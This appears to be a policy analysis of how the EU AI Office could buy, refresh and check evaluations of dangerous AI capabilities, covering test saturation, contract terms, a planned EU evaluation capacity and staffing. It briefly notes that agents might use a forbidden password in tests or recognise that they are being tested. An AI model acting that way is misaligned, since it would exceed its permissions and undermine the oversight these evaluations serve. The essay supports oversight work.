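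Still, even the slower rates are a problem for a fixed set of tests. For example, a set of hacking tasks might take a skilled person between half an hour and 32 hours, and an agent might succeed half the time on the four-hour tasks. The hardest task is three doublings away (8, 16 and 32 hours). At four months per doubling, new agents would solve it half the time after a year, and they would solve nearly every task soon afterwards. The contractor would then have two years left with a test on which strong and much stronger agents get similar scores. At eight months per doubling, the set would last two years instead of one.

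The contractor can't avoid this by writing much harder tasks at the start. To leave room for nine doublings, it would need a task that takes a person 2,048 hours, or about a year of full-time work. It would also have to pay someone to spend that year checking that the task was solvable.

A test that every new agent passes still has some uses. If the threshold for concern is a 2% success rate against small clinics, and agents now succeed 90% of the time, the regulator can stop paying to measure that capability. It can use the same clinics to find out whether safeguards stop the agent, or when small open models catch up with the leading ones. Tests of what an agent tends to do may stay useful for longer, since a more capable agent isn't necessarily more likely to use a forbidden password. But more capable agents may be better at recognising that they are being tested.

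### Keeping the tests current

The tender's on-demand orders are the most useful protection the Commission already has, provided it still has money for them when it needs them. If it held back €600,000 of Lot 2's €2 million, it could order two new imitation networks late in the contract and still have €100,000 for computing. The contractor might not have engineers free at the right moment, so a small yearly fee to keep a few available might be worth paying.

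Replacing part of the test set every year would be more predictable. The contractor should keep some tasks from one year to the next, so that people can tell whether scores rose because agents improved or because the new tasks were easier. If last year's best agent solved 40% of the shared tasks and this year's solves 60%, the improvement is probably real, as long as the tasks haven't leaked. The new tasks also have to be much harder. If the length of task agents can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, so hacking tests may need new tasks twice a year. Tests for discrimination in hiring could probably last longer.

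Research grants could supply some of the new methods. Projects funded under the Horizon Europe topic that closed in October 2025 are expected to help the AI Office carry out its own evaluations, according to the call text on Ideal-ist, a site about EU digital research funding. Contractors will still have to turn the published methods into private tests.

Break clauses let a buyer leave a contract at fixed points, such as the end of each year, if the work is no longer useful. NIST's one-year agreements with optional extensions have much the same effect. These terms suit the buyer better than the supplier. A small non-profit will struggle to recruit a virologist if it can promise only a year's work, and it may raise its price to cover the risk. A fairer clause would require several months' notice and payment for work already under way. It would also let the buyer change the tasks before resorting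 to ending the contract, within EU law's limits on changing a signed contract without a new competition.

Sharing tools saves the most money when every institute needs the same one. Simulated networks are good candidates for sharing because they take months to build. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre are to develop a platform, due at the end of 2026, on which hospitals, power companies and public authorities can find out how well AI defends their systems. The European Commission wants the two bodies to adapt existing simulated networks for the platform rather than build new ones, and to let companies contribute their own.

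The Commission doesn't intend this platform for checking whether models comply with the AI Act, which it says requires different skills and resources. The testing method does require them, but an imitation hospital network is much the same whether an agent attacks or defends it. The AI Office could probably reuse the design, but it would need to change the details because too many people will have seen the original for it to serve as a secret test.

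### The planned EU evaluation capacity

The action plan of 7 July 2026 also deals with the shortage of European evaluators. The European Commission found that most of the leading organisations that test models for others before release are based outside the EU, and it considers it urgent to have some of that expertise and equipment in the EU. It doesn't list the organisations it counted, but the claim is plausible, since the Commission's own contract on chemical and biological risks went to a consortium led by a Californian non-profit. ECO's *Comissão Europeia vai criar estrutura para avaliar modelos de IA* (2026) also notes that UK AISI was among the first to evaluate Mythos when it appeared, while most European organisations had no access.

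The European Commission plans a call to set up an "EU evaluation capacity" that would assess what AI models can do and whether companies' safeguards work, and warn of new risks early. The capacity must cover cybersecurity and may cover biotechnology and other fields. It should be operating in 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

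By early December 2026, no call, budget or legal form for it appeared to be public. The word "call" could mean a procurement contract or a grant, which affects who owns the tests. ECO asked the Commission for details on the day of the announcement but had no answer by the time it published its article.

Later funding announcements haven't settled the matter:

- On 1 September the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre opened a call worth up to €96 million. ECCC (2026) lists seven topics, and none is an evaluation capacity. The closest is €15 million for AI-based security tools.
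- On 17 November the Commission opened Horizon Europe calls worth €297 million. The topics in the European Commission's *Commission launches over €290 million to boost EU tech sovereignty and beyond* include advanced AI with "safety by design", but no evaluation centre.
- On 4 December the Commission amended the work programme of Digital Europe, the fund behind the six-lot tender. The European Commission's *Digital Europe Programme amended to support the deployment of innovative digital capacities* mentions new cybersecurity actions and support for trustworthy AI without naming the evaluation capacity. The detailed annex may still provide for it.

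The 2027 date looks tight. The six-lot tender took almost seven months from its opening in July 2025 to the first known winner. If a call for the new capacity opened in January 2027 and took as long, the Commission would have a winner around August, leaving four months of the year to hire people, secure a building and prepare tests. A grant might take longer, since applicants to the cybersecurity call have four and a half months just to write their proposals. An existing organisation could start much sooner than a new one, which may favour a consortium of national institutes and universities.

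The Commission also wants this body to fill two roles that are in some tension. It should support the AI Office's regulatory work, but also help companies comply with the AI Act and the Code of Practice by testing their models as an independent outside evaluator. It won't certify compliance. The Code requires companies to give the AI Office any available reports from outside evaluators, so the same tests could serve both purposes.

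Suppose the new body tests Alder's office agent at Alder's request and finds it safe. A year later, the AI Office suspects that the agent is dangerous and asks the same body for advice. To confirm this, its staff would have to say that their earlier report, which Alder may have paid for, was wrong. The call should therefore specify who pays for such tests and bar anyone who tested a model for its developer from later investigating it.

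Being based in Europe won't give the body access to American models either. It would need the companies' consent unless the Commission appointed the body's staff as experts under Article 92. The action plan also promises guidance on how companies should give European organisations access to models with advanced hacking abilities, and measures for when a company or a foreign government withdraws that access. The guidance will create no new duties for the companies, which seems a serious weakness after the American order that took Fable 5 offline for British and European users.

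### Hiring a team or buying one

The main argument for an in-house team is that its members remember what the final report leaves out. A report might record that an agent broke into 6% of the clinics, but not the three scaffolds that failed before one worked, or the odd behaviour that someone noticed but never had time to investigate. In-house staff can return to these details when the next model arrives, but if a contractor ran the tests, its staff take that knowledge to their next client. Secret tests are also safer in-house, since contracting out the work may mean sharing them with a lead contractor, three subcontractors and a cloud company.

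These advantages depend on keeping staff. An office whose testers leave after a year or two can lose as much knowledge as one that changes contractors, and it may have fewer written records because its testers, unlike contractors, did not have to deliver any.

Supporters of buying evaluations say it is faster, but the two sides often mean different things by speed. A contractor that already has a team can start within weeks of signing a contract, while the AI Office's latest call for candidates, which closed in September 2026, is meant to fill posts throughout 2027. Buying is therefore the faster way to acquire a skill the Office lacks, but once the Office has its own team, that team is faster because it needs no contract to start work.

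The stronger argument for buying is the need for specialist skills. Suppose an expert on nerve agents costs €150,000 a year as an employee or €1,500 a day as a contractor. Buying is cheaper if the Office needs the expert for fewer than 100 days a year, as it will for most rare subjects. An expert with only 30 days of relevant work a year would also get bored, lose touch with laboratory work, or end up writing briefing notes. But the Office should try hardest to employ engineers who can build scaffolds and read transcripts, because every test needs them.

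A regulator that buys evaluations still needs skilled staff, because it can't tell whether a contractor has done the work well if it can't do any of the work itself. British nuclear regulators expect each power station operator to remain an "intelligent customer", which means knowing enough to specify the work it buys, supervise it and judge the result. The same standard makes sense for a body that buys AI tests. A capable official can rerun a contractor's test with a better scaffold and see whether a reported success rate of 2% holds, instead of having to accept the figure in the summary.

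The number of checks matters as well as their quality. Suppose contractors deliver 25 test reports in a year and three contain a serious mistake. If the Office repeats five of the tests, chosen at random, it has about a 50% chance of picking at least one of the three. If it repeats ten, the chance rises to about 80%. If each repeat takes two people two weeks, ten would take one person 40 weeks, or most of a working year, which is a small amount of work for finding out whether the other reports can be trusted.

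A rough minimum might be twelve people: two for each of the five risk lots, one who knows the subject and one who can run the tests, and two for the shared interface. The AI Office's safety unit could probably spare them in a quiet month. But the Office also has to answer alerts from the scientific panel and finish its criteria for outside evaluators, and the European Commission has said it might grade embedded evaluators as well. A contested evaluation like Alder's could easily occupy six technical people for several months. If two such cases came at once, the Office would need 24 technical staff, and if it had fewer, it would probably drop its checks of the contractors' reports first.
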